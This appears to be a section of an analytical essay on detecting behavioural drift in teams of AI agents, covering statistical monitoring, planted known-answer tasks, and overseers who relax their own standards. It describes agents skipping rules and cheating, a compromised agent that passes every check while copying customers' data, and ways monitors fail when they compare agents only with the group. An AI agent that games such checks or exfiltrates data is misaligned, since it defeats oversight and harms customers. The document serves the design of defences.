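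Some removals will be mistakes, so the company should keep the records it needs to reverse them. These include the agent's settings, memory files and rejected work, the reason for its removal, and the version of the standard that the detector used. When a company replaces four holdouts over four months, each agent looks as if it had a separate fault. With these records, a reviewer could test all four on the known cases, and if they all passed, the company could restore them. However, memory files may contain customers' private data, so the company may have to limit what it keeps and for how long.

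### Measuring the group's distance from the reference

A company can also look for drift before any detector flags an agent. Let *r* be the fixed reference for some behaviour, *m* the group's average and *s* the standard deviation among its members. The average squared distance of the agents from the reference is then

(*m* − *r*)² + *s*².

The first term measures how far the group as a whole has moved, and the second how much its members differ from one another. A detector that compares agents only with their group ignores the first term. The table uses the earlier team of twenty, in which agents skipped a rule on 2% of their tasks before drifting and on about 40% afterwards:

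| Drifted agents | Group's distance from the reference | Standard deviation among agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 19 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Each agent that drifts moves the group further from the reference, but the differences among agents grow only until half the team has drifted, then shrink. If the company watched only those differences, the second half of the drift would look like a recovery.

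Comparing agents with one another is still useful early on. Suppose the company slips 200 known tasks a week into the team's work, spread evenly among the agents. If nobody has drifted, it should find about four skipped rules and only rarely more than ten. One drifted agent raises the expected number to about eight, which could easily be chance, and two raise it to about twelve. The company would probably miss the first drifted agent if it checked only the group's total, but it would find that agent by comparing each one with the group's mean. It needs both measurements. It should also count how many agents fail, because an average can hide agents that have moved in opposite directions.

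### What attackers and incomplete rules can do

If outliers are protected, attackers can pose as them. An agent under an attacker's control could quote the rule against special-casing, report real faults and pass every known case while it copied customers' data. In the example of the 1,000 teams, suppose the faulty agents learned to pass the check 90% of the time instead of 10%. Only 12% of the agents that passed would then be holdouts, the same share as before the check, so the check would no longer help identify them.

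The company can make this harder by keeping the cases secret, changing them often and making them look like ordinary work. Passing should protect an agent from removal for being unusual, but it should not give the agent extra permissions or exempt it from other security checks.

Written values are also incomplete. The instructions for the sepsis task, for example, contained two goals that no program could meet together and did not say which mattered more. Srinivasan and colleagues used the single agent's choice as their target, so that target was only as good as the agent's judgement. Their safety score was incomplete too, because a program that treated every patient, at $4,000 each, would have caught every case and got a perfect score.

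When a rule doesn't cover a case or contradicts another rule, the agents can ask the people responsible for it, who should add their answer to the reference. But if agents ask about everything, the work stops, and people who lose patience with an authority are likely to find ways round it. Dulac and colleagues listed excessive caution and slow decisions among the risks to NASA's independent authority, partly because both would reduce support for it.

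### When the overseers drift

The people who hold the outside standard can drift too. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) discusses an essay in which Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to companies that deploy AI. Language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker has hidden other instructions in the text they read. Companies still let them take actions with serious consequences. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax their checks or drop human review. Rehberger objects that they mistake a lack of successful attacks for good security. Willison had long worried that nobody would care until such an attack caused serious and widely reported economic harm.

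This is an argument by analogy, and only data from inside these companies would show how quickly they relax their checks. The simulations of NASA's authority support the argument somewhat, because in them long success made the authority less effective even when it was working well.

Drift among overseers could undo the other remedies, because the overseers control the fixed reference. Suppose a manager approves each new shortcut a few weeks after the team adopts it, so the written rule keeps changing to match the team's behaviour. A detector that applies the rule correctly will then flag the holdouts, as it would if it compared them with the group directly.

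A company can check its reviewers in much the same way as its agents, by slipping finished work it has already judged into their queue and tracking how often they approve a cheat. It can also give every exception an expiry date, so that the original rule returns unless someone makes the case for the exception again. But renewal can itself become routine. NASA waived its launch constraint on the O-rings for six flights in a row, and the manager with authority to grant those waivers also ran the booster project. Exceptions should therefore be renewed by someone who doesn't need the work finished.
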